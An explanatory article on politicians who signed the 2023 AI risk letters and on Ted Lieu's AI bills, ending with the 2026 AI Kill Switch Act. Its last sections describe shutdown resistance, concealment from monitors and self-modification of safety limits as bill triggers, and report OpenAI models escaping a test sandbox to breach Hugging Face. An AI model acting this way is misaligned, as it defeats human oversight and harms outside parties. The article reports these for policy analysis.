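# Politicians who signed the 2023 AI risk letters: Ted Lieu, Andrew Yang, Audrey Tang and others

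## The two 2023 letters and the politicians who signed them

In spring 2023, two American nonprofits each published a short text about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and invited people to sign it. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), which campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, dated its open letter 22 March. The letter, which became known as the pause letter, asked AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, released the extinction statement, a single sentence that ranks the risk of human extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

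Researchers and executives made up most of the signatories of each letter, but a few politicians also signed. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, and Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, signed the extinction statement. Andrew Yang, who ran for US president in 2020 and later co-founded the Forward Party, signed the pause letter. The term "political signatory" is broader than "politician" and covers anyone who held, had held or had run for public office, as well as anyone who had held a senior post in a government or an intergovernmental body.

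### What each text asked for

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all labs to pause immediately, for at least six months, the training of any model more powerful than GPT-4. OpenAI had released GPT-4, then its strongest language model, eight days before the date on the letter. The pause had to be public and verifiable, and every key developer had to take part. If the labs could not arrange this quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium.

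The threshold was the weakest part of the design because the letter gave no test for whether a system was "more powerful" than GPT-4. Staff at the Future of Life Institute (FLI) addressed this objection on 31 March in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). They offered the total computation used in a training run as a proxy and suggested that a pause could apply above some level of it, but they gave no figure. They also stressed how little the pause would stop. Other AI research could continue, existing products could stay on the market, and only a very small group of developers had the means to exceed the threshold.

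Labs and independent experts were to use the six months to write shared safety protocols, overseen by outside auditors and strict enough to make any complying system "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". FLI cited the 1975 Asilomar conference as a precedent, because scientists who had halted some experiments with recombinant DNA agreed there on rules for resuming them. FLI expected new laws and agencies to take longer than six months.

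The letter also has a list of what FLI wanted developers and policymakers to build, "at a minimum":

- regulators dedicated to AI
- oversight and tracking of highly capable systems and of large pools of computing power
- watermarks and provenance records, to tell real material from synthetic and to trace leaked models
- auditing and certification
- liability for harm that AI causes
- public funding for technical safety research
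- institutions able to cope with economic and political disruption, especially to democracy

A legislature could enact every item on that list without a pause. Someone could therefore sign because they supported the list and regard the six-month pause as a slogan, or the reverse.

The extinction statement is far less specific. In 22 words, it says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. It sets no threshold or deadline and names no institution or addressee. On its *Statement on AI Risk* page, the Center for AI Safety explained that it kept the statement short because people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and a succinct sentence would open up discussion and make it common knowledge how many experts shared the concern. A legislator who wanted a licensing agency and one who wanted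 only a larger research budget could both sign without contradicting themselves. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the companies that a pause would have hit hardest, could also sign, and all three did.

### The political signatories

The table includes people whose entries on the signature lists state a political or government role. The wording of each role is the same as in the entry or close to it.

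| Status in 2023 | Name | Role as signed | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving elected legislator | Ted Lieu | Congressman, US House of Representatives | Extinction statement |
| Serving minister | Audrey Tang | Digital minister, Taiwan; chair, National Institute of Cyber Security | Extinction statement |
| Peer | Nicholas Fairfax (Lord Fairfax) | Member, House of Lords | Extinction statement |
| Peer | Lord Strathcarron | Peer, House of Lords | Extinction statement |
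| Former head of state | Kersti Kaljulaid | Former president of Estonia | Extinction statement |
| Former head of government | Baburam Bhattarai | Former prime minister of Nepal | Extinction statement |
| Former minister | Luis Videgaray | Senior lecturer, MIT; former minister, Mexico | Extinction statement |
| Former UN official | Angela Kane | Former High Representative for Disarmament Affairs | Extinction statement |
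| Former official | Andy Weber | Former US assistant secretary of defense for nuclear, chemical and biological defense programs | Extinction statement |
| Former official | Allison Macfarlane | Former chairman, US Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Extinction statement |
| Former official | Mark Beall | Former director of AI strategy and policy, US Department of Defense | Extinction statement |
| Former official | Roberto Baldoni | Former director general, Italy's National Cybersecurity Agency | Extinction statement |
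| Former adviser | James Phillips | Former special adviser to the UK prime minister for science and technology | Both |
| Serving diplomat | Eugenio Vargas Garcia | Tech diplomat, Brazilian consulate general, San Francisco | Both |
| Party leader, former candidate | Andrew Yang | Co-chair, Forward Party; presidential candidate 2020 | Pause letter |
| Former legislator | Timothy Wirth | Retired US senator | Pause letter |
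| Former legislator | Teresa Riera Madurell | Professor; former member of the European Parliament | Pause letter |
| Former minister | Joan Manuel del Pozo | Professor; former minister of education and universities, Spain | Pause letter |
| Party leader | Sergio Martínez de Lahidalga | President, Alianza Futurista | Pause letter |

Lieu is the only person in the table who held elected office at the time. Tang held an appointed post, and the House of Lords is the unelected chamber of the British parliament. Most of the rest had left office, and several had worked on the kinds of risk to which the extinction statement compares AI. Kane had worked on disarmament, Macfarlane on nuclear safety, and Weber on nuclear, chemical and biological defence, so they could draw on professional experience in judging the comparison with nuclear war. Beall was unusual among the former officials in having held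 a government job focused on AI.

The three best-known signatories then took different approaches. Lieu introduced legislation, including a 2023 bill for a national AI commission and a July 2026 bill for an AI "kill switch". Tang worked through public deliberation. Yang held no office, so he could only argue and campaign.

The pause letter had a different set of signatories. A blog post, *List of Signatories in the Letter* (2023), preserves the first 1,377 entries. Yang is sixth, after Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Elon Musk, Steve Wozniak and Yuval Noah Harari, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) named him on 29 March as one of the signatories its readers would know. Besides the people in the table, the list includes a retired US diplomat, Geoffrey Odlum, and a former Austrian "tech ambassador", Martin Rauchbauer. None of these entries describes a serving legislator or minister.

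Politicians in office seem somewhat more willing to sign a sentence about priorities than a concrete demand, but many have since supported one. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* calls for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems, and the British campaign group counts more than 100 parliamentarians from several parties as supporters. Timing probably explains part of the difference between the two 2023 letters. FLI recruited its first signatories among researchers and industry figures, before most legislators had a position on AI. Some legislators also preferred to write their own text. The Jerusalem Post reported that twelve members of the European Parliament who were working on EU rules for AI responded to FLI's letter within weeks by asking Joe Biden, then US president, and Ursula von der Leyen, the head of the European Commission, to hold a world summit on AI.

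The table certainly misses people, because signatories chose how to describe themselves. The astronomer Martin Rees signed the extinction statement as a Cambridge professor, although he had sat in the House of Lords since 2005. Jason Burnett signed it as chair of the Packard Foundation's board and left out that he had been mayor of Carmel-by-the-Sea in California. Danielle Allen appears on the pause letter as a Harvard professor, although she had campaigned for governor of Massachusetts until early 2022. Videgaray's entry is also wrong to call him a former minister of "Interior and Exterior Relations", since he had run Mexico's finance ministry and then its foreign ministry.

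### How the organisations checked the names

FLI had a bad first week. Someone shared the letter on social media before the planned release, and pranksters added names. Hendrix (2023), in *AI Researchers, Executives Call for Pause on Training New Systems*, reported that FLI had to remove false signatures for OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and for Bill Gates, among others. On 29 March the list still included a massage therapist called John Wick, the name of a film assassin. (Altman and Gates both appear on the extinction statement, which came out two months later.)

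By 31 March FLI said that it had improved its process and that all signatories at the top of the list were genuine, but it did not say how many names that covered. Yang, in sixth place, would be covered on any reading. Wirth, at number 330, is less certain, especially because *List of Signatories in the Letter* repeats his description word for word at number 652 under the name Elias Sundqvist. The same copy has many duplicates (Craig Peters of Getty Images is both 13th and 68th), so its 1,377 entries represent somewhat fewer people.

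FLI now describes two levels of checking for its open letters. Every published signature goes through email verification, spam and duplicate filters, and staff review. A "verified" label means that FLI has been in direct contact with the person or that the person has declared the signature publicly online. The Center for AI Safety started with a stricter rule. It said in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) that it had confirmed signatories by email or through personal contact. Its launch had no comparable run of false names.

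No available copy of either list is complete enough to count the politicians who signed. FLI's page showed 31,810 signatures in August 2026, and the surviving copy of the early entries covers about 4 percent of them. Even the total is uncertain, because two MIT students who studied the letter in May 2023 put it at over 50,000, while FLI reported more than 30,000 that September. Vetting may account for the gap, though FLI has not said so. The longest published copy of the extinction statement's list, from October 2024, ends at a "Show More" button that hides an unknown number of names. By January 2026 the Center for AI Safety displayed a much shorter selection, which kept Lieu, Tang and Kane but dropped the peers and the former heads of state and government. That looks like an editorial choice and is not evidence that anyone withdrew.

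### What early signatories meant by signing

The two students, Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, studied whether a signature shows which policy the signer supports. For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) wrote to the first hundred signatories of the pause letter who had public email addresses, and to nearly all of the early signatories from MIT. They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions and spoke personally with 21 signatories. Some of the others answered separate questions on a form about whether a moratorium was necessary and whether it would happen.

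Almost none of them had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Quite a few doubted that a pause was realistic or even the right step, and most did not share the letter's more apocalyptic fears. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. One anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter. Some did support a pause, including the neuroethicist Peter Reiner, who called it "a particularly wise decision", but even they had little confidence that it would happen.

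They signed for other reasons. All of them thought AI development was moving too fast. Some wanted to give cautious companies cover to slow down. Others wanted to influence governments. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, said that a thousand signatures would make no difference but that regulators would. Nearly everyone hoped to get the public's attention. They agreed that AI could not be left to the free market alone, but disagreed widely about what to do. James Koppel, a software researcher, considered any system more powerful than GPT-4 unsafe to develop, while Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive who signed the same letter, did not want OpenAI or any other company to stop its work.

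This evidence is thin in some respects. Struckman and Kupiec wrote the paper for a university course, and they acknowledge that their sample was tiny and biased. About three quarters of their emails brought no contribution, and none of the participants they name is a politician. A politician may well read a text more carefully than a professor does, since opponents will quote it back. But a politician has at least as much reason to value the publicity, the motive the researchers mentioned most. I would be claiming too much if I treated Vardi as typical of Yang.

 

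Still, the study is enough to show that signing a letter doesn't necessarily mean supporting its proposals. Yang's name on the pause letter shows that he was worried about the pace of AI and was willing to say so in public. Only his own words can show whether he wanted the labs to stop for six months, or wanted any of the seven institutions on FLI's list. FLI acknowledged in its FAQs that its staff had drafted the letter with Bengio, Russell and the heads of several AI organisations, that the other signatories had no part in the drafting, and that not all of them agreed with it completely.

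After the March letter, the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) recommended that governments register large concentrations of computing power and require a licence before a company deploys a powerful system. The March letter mentions tracking, auditing and certification but not licences, so nobody endorsed licensing by signing it. Lieu and Tang, who signed the extinction statement, agreed only that a risk deserves priority, so any specific measure either of them later backed was a separate decision.

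FLI's 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, with 134,015 signatures by 2026, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable, and strong public buy-in. This goes well beyond both 2023 texts, since the pause letter called for a pause of at least six months and the extinction statement called for no restrictions. A separate 2025 appeal, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, urged governments to agree on international limits for AI by the end of 2026. A politician who signed in 2023 could refuse to sign either 2025 appeal without contradiction.

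## Ted Lieu's 2023 bills on a national AI commission and nuclear launch

Ted Lieu was campaigning for AI regulation well before his name appeared on the extinction statement on 30 May 2023. He published a newspaper essay on 23 January, then introduced a House resolution on 26 January and the nuclear launch bill on 26 April. He introduced the commission bill on 20 June, three weeks after the statement, but had already promised it in the January essay, so the statement can't have given him the idea for either bill.

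### What worried Lieu in 2023

Lieu is one of the few members of Congress with a computer science degree. His New York Times essay *I’m a Congressman Who Codes. A.I. Freaks Me Out* (2023) opens with a paragraph about autonomous weapons in the streets, biased automated decisions and devastating cyberattacks. Lieu then says that ChatGPT wrote that paragraph in a few seconds.

The harms he described in his own words were more ordinary. Teachers could no longer easily tell who had written an essay, and fake videos looked real. A Tesla in self-driving mode had apparently malfunctioned in a San Francisco tunnel pile-up that injured nine people, though he conceded that the cause was not fully established. Social media algorithms had helped radicalise terrorists. Police facial recognition was less accurate for people with darker skin, and Madison Square Garden had used the technology to keep out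 lawyers whose firms were suing it. In a later interview with The New Republic, *There's a Lot We Don't Know*, Lieu added voice cloning, which he said needed about half an hour of recorded speech.

All of these involve systems already in use, and none of them threatens humanity as a whole. The extinction statement concerns a danger nobody had observed, probably from systems nobody had built yet. People with either worry can end up supporting the same regulator, but the two worries require different evidence. A car regulator can learn from crashes, while a regulator worried about extinction has to act before the first case.

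Three days after the essay, Lieu introduced a resolution that ChatGPT had drafted from a two-sentence prompt. *Rep Lieu Introduces First Federal Legislation Ever Written by Artificial Intelligence* (2023), from Lieu's office, includes the prompt and the resulting text, which has four "whereas" clauses on the benefits and risks of AI and a single resolution that the House supports Congress focusing on AI. The measure would not have required anyone to do anything. Lieu didn't need to edit the draft, according to TIME, and he treated that as part of the point. In an article his office republished, he offered the prompt, which told ChatGPT to write as Lieu, as an example of how deceptive AI can be.

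Lieu seems to have given no public reason for signing the extinction statement. The Center for AI Safety lists his name and office without a comment, and his essay and resolution do not mention extinction. That August he told TIME that he opposed rules that would harm innovation if other countries were not adopting them, "unless we actually have to". That view is compatible with thinking extinction risk deserves priority, but it is very different from the position of the pause letter, which he didn't sign.

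### How the commission would have worked

Lieu introduced the *National AI Commission Act* (2023) with Ken Buck, a Colorado Republican, and Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat. It would have created an independent 20-member commission within the legislative branch, with ten appointees from each party and one co-chair from each.

The president would appoint eight members, and the Republican and Democratic leaders in the House and Senate would appoint three each. To stop a president from filling all eight places with allies, the bill let the opposing party's leader in each chamber submit five names, and the president would have to choose two from each list. Each party would therefore have ten members, six appointed by its congressional leaders and four by the president.

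Every commission member needed a proven background in at least one of four fields: computer science or AI; government, including national security; industry and the workforce; or civil society, which included ethicists, civil liberties specialists and artists. No single field could supply a majority of members. Because the industry category covered both company executives and labour representatives, the bill did not guarantee unions a seat.

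Each deadline after the first depended on the one before it. The dates below are the latest possible for each step if the bill had become law on the day it was introduced.

| Step | Deadline in the bill | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment of all members | 45 days after enactment | 4 August 2023 |
| First meeting | 60 days after enactment | 19 August 2023 |
| Interim report | Six months after all appointments | 4 February 2024 |
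| Final report | Six months after the interim report | 4 August 2024 |
| Follow-up report | One year after the final report | 4 August 2025 |
| End of the commission | 30 days after the follow-up report | 3 September 2025 |

The interim report had to include proposals for any urgent regulation or enforcement. The final report had to recommend a comprehensive and binding framework, and the follow-up report was for corrections. The six months allowed for the interim report began only once every member had been appointed, so a party leader could have held up all three reports by delaying a single appointment. The bill set no penalty for missing the 45-day appointment deadline.

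The commission would review how federal agencies divided up AI oversight and whether they had the capacity for it. It would also sort applications by risk, from unacceptable to minimal, much as the European Union's draft AI Act did. One clause, close to the concerns of the 2023 letters, directed the commission to study whether a new body could oversee powerful general-purpose systems.

The bill gave the commission no power to make rules, license a model, fine a company or stop a training run. It required federal agencies, but not companies, to supply information on request, and it gave the commission no subpoena power. If the commission could not get documents or testimony, it could only notify congressional committees and investigators. Congress would not have had to vote on the recommendations. The bill authorised no money, although agencies could lend staff.

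### Why a commission before a regulator

Lieu came to the idea through his work on a bill about police use of facial recognition. He and his staff had spent more than two years on it and still had to build support. Facial recognition is only one application of AI, and Congress could not realistically repeat this work for every use. In the January essay he argued instead for a dedicated agency, because an agency can move faster than Congress, employ experts and reverse its own mistakes. His precedent was the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates drugs even though scientists do not fully understand how those drugs act in millions of different bodies.

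But Lieu thought Congress would reject a jump from almost no regulation to a whole new agency. A commission could first work out how to structure the agency, which systems it should cover and what standards should apply. He doubted that a smart toaster needed regulating, but thought a car that can exceed 100 miles an hour did. His original argument for a commission was therefore at least as much about winning votes as about what Congress didn't know. By June the emphasis had shifted towards the lack of knowledge. In his office's *Reps Lieu, Buck, Eshoo and Sen Schatz Introduce Bipartisan, Bicameral Bill* (2023), Lieu said that members of Congress had to be humble about how much they did not know. The agency had also become less certain, since the bill called only for recommendations on any structures "that may be needed".

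An obvious objection to the commission bill is that it would delay regulation. Lieu introduced it less than seven months after ChatGPT's release, but even on schedule, the commission's final report would have arrived more than 13 months after enactment. Congress would then have needed to write and pass a second law, and any new agency would have had to hire people and draft rules.

Some of the bill's supporters gave grounds for this worry. Buck said he wanted Congress to consider expert opinions "before the government takes action". Jason Oxman, head of the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group, praised policymakers for understanding the technology before considering how to regulate it. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists supported the commission for long-term strategy but insisted that Congress also had to act immediately. The Future of Life Institute,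 which had asked for a pause three months earlier, also supported the bill. Its US policy director, Landon Klein, compared the risks of increasingly powerful AI to nuclear weapons and pandemics, as the extinction statement had. Lieu did not make this comparison in his remarks that day.

Section 2 of the bill expressed the "sense of Congress" that the commission should not preclude other AI legislation while its reports were pending, and the interim report was meant for anything urgent. Lieu similarly told TIME that Congress was at an early stage but could still legislate on "certain discrete problems". He had already introduced a bill on one such problem, nuclear launch.

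This reply is legally correct but adds little, because no commission could have stopped Congress from legislating anyway. It is weaker politically, because a member who wants to avoid a vote can always ask to wait for the experts, and section 2 would not have removed that excuse. I still think the bill was a reasonable bet in June 2023 if the alternative was no framework at all.

### What the nuclear launch bill prohibited

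The nuclear launch bill, which would have kept the decision to launch from passing to a machine, came out of Lieu's work on arms control. On 14 April 2023, twelve days before he introduced it, he and Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, reintroduced a bill to stop any president from launching a nuclear first strike without authorisation from Congress (Senator Markey's office, *Bill would prevent any American president from launching a nuclear first strike*, 2023).

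Lieu's House cosponsors at introduction were Buck and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat who was studying machine learning. Their bill, the U.S. Congress' *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023* (2023), would have barred spending federal funds in any fiscal year to use an autonomous weapons system without meaningful human control to launch a nuclear weapon, or to select or engage targets for a launch. Because the ban covered only use, the Pentagon could still have researched, built and tested such a system.

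Two definitions determine how far the ban would have reached:

- An autonomous weapons system is one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The bill took this from Defense Department Directive 3000.09, in whatever version was in force on the day of enactment.
- Meaningful human control requires a human to control the selection and engagement of targets, and also the time, location and manner of use.

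Together they would allow a system that can select and attack targets on its own only if people did the selecting and attacking, with the autonomous function switched off in practice. On a literal reading, software that selects targets but cannot engage them is not an autonomous weapons system, so the ban on target selection might not apply to it.

The nuclear launch bill would not have changed Pentagon policy. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which the bill's findings quote, already committed the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. In a press release published by Framingham Source, the sponsors presented the bill as protection against a future change in that policy. A new administration can rewrite a posture review by itself, but it would need Congress to repeal a spending ban.

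The bill was also stricter than Directive 3000.09, from which it borrowed. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) explains that this does not mean manual control, since a person can assess the situation and deploy a weapon that then operates alone. The directive's review process also allows waivers for urgent military need, which the bill did not.

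### A system that warns and a system that launches

Suppose software monitors radar and satellite data for an incoming attack. One night it detects what look like missiles and puts the probability of a real attack at 90 percent.

In the first version, the software shows this estimate to an officer, who checks other sensors and reports to superiors. The president then decides whether to respond. The software can't select or engage a target, so the nuclear launch bill would not have restricted it. In the second version, the software is authorized to send a launch order to a missile force whenever its estimate passes 85 percent. It chooses the targets and fires with no further human input. The bill would have barred federal funding for using this version.

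In the first version, if the officer has six minutes and the software has been right for years, the officer may simply pass on the estimate. The president may then launch in response to a flock of birds, even though a human controlled every step that the bill covers. The Nuclear Posture Review also requires a human in the loop for actions that *inform* the decision. Warning software that reported straight to the president, with no analyst in between, could therefore violate the Pentagon's policy while complying with Lieu's bill.

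Later texts treat the same two systems differently, as the table shows.

| Text | Status | Software that warns | Software that picks targets | Software that launches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | Pentagon policy | Human in the loop | Human in the loop | Contrary to policy |
| Nuclear launch bill, 2023 | Never passed | Not covered | No funds for an autonomous weapons system without meaningful human control | No funds |
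| Section 1638, defence act for fiscal 2025 | Law | Welcomed, with care | Not mentioned | Contrary to US policy |
| Senate committee draft for fiscal 2027 | Not law by mid-November 2026 | Not banned | Not banned | Banned |

### What became of the two bills

Neither bill got out of committee. The House sent the commission bill to its Science, Space and Technology Committee on 20 June 2023, and LegiScan's *National AI Commission Act* (2023) shows no action after that. The bill had ten cosponsors, five from each party, including the progressive Democrat Pramila Jayapal and the Republican Rob Wittman. Lieu's office had announced that Brian Schatz, a Democratic senator from Hawaii, would introduce a companion bill, but it is not clear that he did. The House task force, which Lieu later co-chaired, took on part of the work planned for the commission, but its members came from Congress instead of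 being outside experts.

The nuclear launch bill was referred to the House Armed Services and Foreign Affairs committees on 26 April 2023, the last action listed in LegiScan's *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023* (2023). It attracted more support, with 20 Democratic and five Republican cosponsors according to AIP's *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023). Markey led the Senate version, which is probably the one covered by *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023) in AGORA, a database of AI legislation. That entry dates the bill 1 May and marks it as defunct. Both House bills lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025, and neither appears to have been reintroduced as a standalone bill.

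Congress instead adopted the nuclear language through its annual defence authorisation act. Markey first tried this in 2023, when he filed an amendment based on the bill, Fox News reported. The provision passed as section 1638 of the act for fiscal 2025, which President Biden signed in December 2024. Lieu's office credits Lieu and Markey with writing it, according to IANS's *Urge China to keep humans over AI in nukes* (2026). The advocacy group Encode says in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that it helped develop the provision, which it describes as the first US policy on AI in nuclear command, control and communications.

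Section 1638 is much weaker than the 2023 bill. In the text given in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, Congress first welcomes AI as a way to strengthen early warning networks and strategic communications. It then declares as US policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", including the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires "positive human actions". The section doesn't ban any spending or define human control. An official who ignored it would be defying declared policy, but the section sets no consequence for doing so.

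Lieu and Markey have since described section 1638 in stronger terms. On 15 September 2026 they wrote to President Trump that the United States "already requires" AI to respect the principle of a human in the loop, and asked him to obtain the same commitment from Xi Jinping. The phrase "human in the loop" comes from Pentagon policy and is not in section 1638. Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD’s AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024) noted that Xi had already agreed with Biden on human control of nuclear weapons in Lima in November 2024. The letter therefore sought to renew that commitment under a new president.

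A real prohibition came closer in 2026. On 5 June Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite Directive 3000.09 within 90 days. Five days later the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence act for fiscal 2027 that would ban AI from any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, connected this to the 2023 proposal by Lieu, Markey, Beyer and Buck, though most of the surrounding text follows a bill by the Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons. Senator Elissa Slotkin's office (2026) presented the safeguards as her AI Guardrails Act, in a statement explaining why she had voted against the whole draft. The committee left out a ban on AI targeting of nuclear weapons, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed on 2 June and the 2023 bill had attempted.

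The House draft was far less detailed. It told the Pentagon to update its policy on autonomous weapons within a year and left most of the content to the department. The House passed its act by 216 votes to 212 in July (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). Senate Democrats had blocked the Senate's version on 14 July over the war with Iran (CBS News, 2026, *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections*). In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the text the House had passed with a Senate text that only the committee had approved. On 12 November, Democrats were still trying to change the act in a dispute over an unrelated section (Ioanes, 2026, *Democrats push to remove US-Israel tech measure from defense bill*).

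## Ted Lieu from the House task force to the AI Kill Switch Act

In February 2024, while the commission bill sat in committee, Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker, and Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader, created the House task force, which needed no new law. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, chaired it, with Lieu as co-chair. It had 24 members, twelve from each party, according to *Reps Lieu and Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Advance American Leadership* (2026), from Lieu's office. They came from 20 House committees and consulted more than 100 outside experts. Anna Eshoo and Don Beyer, who had each sponsored one of Lieu's 2023 bills, were members.

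The task force could only give advice. Unlike a House committee, it could not amend bills or send them to the floor. When it finished its work, Jeffries said he hoped the result would be "instructive for enlightened legislative action" (*House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Delivers Report*, 2024, from Jeffries' office).

### The task force's report

The report came out on 17 December 2024, with 66 key findings and 89 recommendations in 15 chapters. It favoured regulating AI sector by sector, so that the agencies already responsible for medicines or banks would also deal with AI in those fields. It also favoured having Congress solve problems incrementally, as it came to understand them, rather than write one comprehensive law.

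This was far less comprehensive than the framework the commission bill was meant to produce. The incremental approach has an advantage, since a bank regulator knows far more about lending than a new AI agency would. It works less well for a general-purpose model, because the same system can write code, answer medical questions and search for security flaws, and no existing agency is responsible for all of that.

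None of the report's 15 chapters was about human extinction or loss of control over AI. The chapter on open models, which anyone can download, recommended assessing how much AI adds to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, but found little evidence so far for restricting such models. The Center for AI Policy, a group focused on catastrophic risk, praised the report's "risk-based approach" and said Congress still had to develop appropriate laws. Lieu had signed the extinction statement 18 months earlier, but the report is weak evidence about his own view because it reflects what 24 members of two parties could agree on.

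Some of the recommendations matched bills that members had already written. Beyer said in Augusta Free Press' *House task force on AI releases first report of recommendations* that the report backed a permanent National AI Research Resource, which his CREATE AI Act would establish. Lieu and Obernolte introduced their own package, the American Leadership in AI Act, on 27 April 2026. It combines more than 20 bipartisan proposals, including voluntary testing standards, shared research resources, whistleblower protections and heavier penalties for AI-enabled fraud. Lieu told CNBC in *AI bill would crack down on deepfake distribution and protect whistleblowers* (2026) that the bill "is not designed to be controversial."

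Even so, the official record of the *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026) shows no action since the House referred the package to seven committees on the day it was introduced. The closest thing to a success is the Take It Down Act of May 2025, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Its sponsors introduced it six months before the task force's report appeared, so the task force can't take much credit.

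### What the kill switch bill would require

Lieu's next bill, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), was far more ambitious. He introduced it on 23 July 2026 with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. It would require the largest AI companies to be able to shut down their systems and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to do so. The secretary would act through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend American networks.

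The bill covers AI systems whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices. A company can't avoid the threshold by training on its own cheaper chips, because the test uses the market price. Cloud prices tend to fall, however, so $100 million will buy larger training runs over time. Still, an official could check this threshold, unlike the one in the pause letter.

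A company has duties under the bill if it operates such a system, offers it to others through a hosted service or similar channel, and had at least $500 million in gross revenue "from such technology" in the previous calendar year, counting the revenue of affiliates. *OpenAI cyber incident fuels Capitol Hill action* (2026), an article on Lieu's website, described the revenue condition as $500 million in company revenue a year. Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* came closer, describing it as $500 million from the model.

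The bill's wording leaves unclear whether revenue is counted for each model separately or for all of a developer's expensive models together. Suppose a rich developer launches its best system in March 2027, having earned nothing from it in 2026. If models count separately, the system could fall outside the bill until January 2028, by which time the developer may have replaced it. If they count together, revenue from the older models would bring the system under the bill at once. CISA could settle the question, because the bill requires it to update the definitions of covered companies and systems within 90 days and every year after that. It could also use this power to exempt companies.

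Within the same 90 days, CISA would have to issue a rule requiring each covered company to maintain the technical ability to:

- stop a model from running
- cut off all its users
- suspend particular accounts or patterns of use that the company or the government considers risky
- shut the system down altogether

CISA would also have to consider gentler measures, such as slowing a model down, disabling one capability or moving customers to an earlier version. The bill doesn't require companies to rehearse a shutdown, and it doesn't mention stopping a training run, which was the pause letter's main demand.

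The secretary's emergency power depends on a "covered incident", which has to happen outside red-teaming (adversarial testing in a controlled environment) or "other structured testing". Any of these would count:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut a system down
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
- concealment by the system of its capabilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
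- loss of control, meaning that the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend

Under the bill, an incident can count as loss of control even if it causes no damage. The bill gives examples, such as a system that changes its own safety restrictions or gains access to its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), but its general definition is broader. Read literally, it could include an office assistant that reorganises someone's files for reasons nobody gave it, so CISA might receive a great many reports. But a bill that applied only after ten deaths would do little against the danger described in the extinction statement, and this is the first of Lieu's AI bills aimed at anything close to that danger.

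The secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence before determining that an incident has occurred, but neither has a veto. If the secretary determines that one has occurred, the company can be ordered to take action in proportion to it. The company must then preserve the model's weights and activity records, warn users where practicable and confirm that it has complied. CISA must verify its compliance, and the secretary must report the order to Congress.

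| Step | Deadline in the bill |
|---|---|
| CISA's rule on shutdown capability | 90 days after enactment |
| CISA's voluntary standards for shutting systems down | 180 days after enactment |
| Company's report of a covered incident | 15 days after becoming aware of it |
| Company's request that the secretary reconsider an order | 48 hours after the order |
| Decision on that request | Five days; silence counts as refusal |
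| Petition to the federal appeals court in Washington | 60 days after the order |

A company would have to obey an order while the secretary reconsidered it. The bill sets no expiry date for orders, so a shutdown could last until the secretary lifted it or a court intervened.

The maximum penalty is $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for breaches of the emergency provisions. For a company that earns $500 million a year from its system, the higher figure is about 15 times its daily revenue. A company earning $20 billion a year takes in about $55 million a day, and might decide it could afford to disobey for a while. The secretary could also ask the attorney general to sue, which may deter a large company more than the fine. DW observed that even if the bill succeeded, it would rely on the cooperation of private companies.

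### Would it have covered the Hugging Face breach?

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking an internal cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI disclosed its involvement on 21 July, and Lieu and Moran introduced their bill two days later. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) presents the bill as a response to the breach.

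The breach can't explain the bill's wording, though it may explain its timing. The draft on Lieu's website is date-stamped 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the breach and a week before OpenAI linked its own models to it, which helps explain why the text fits the breach so badly.

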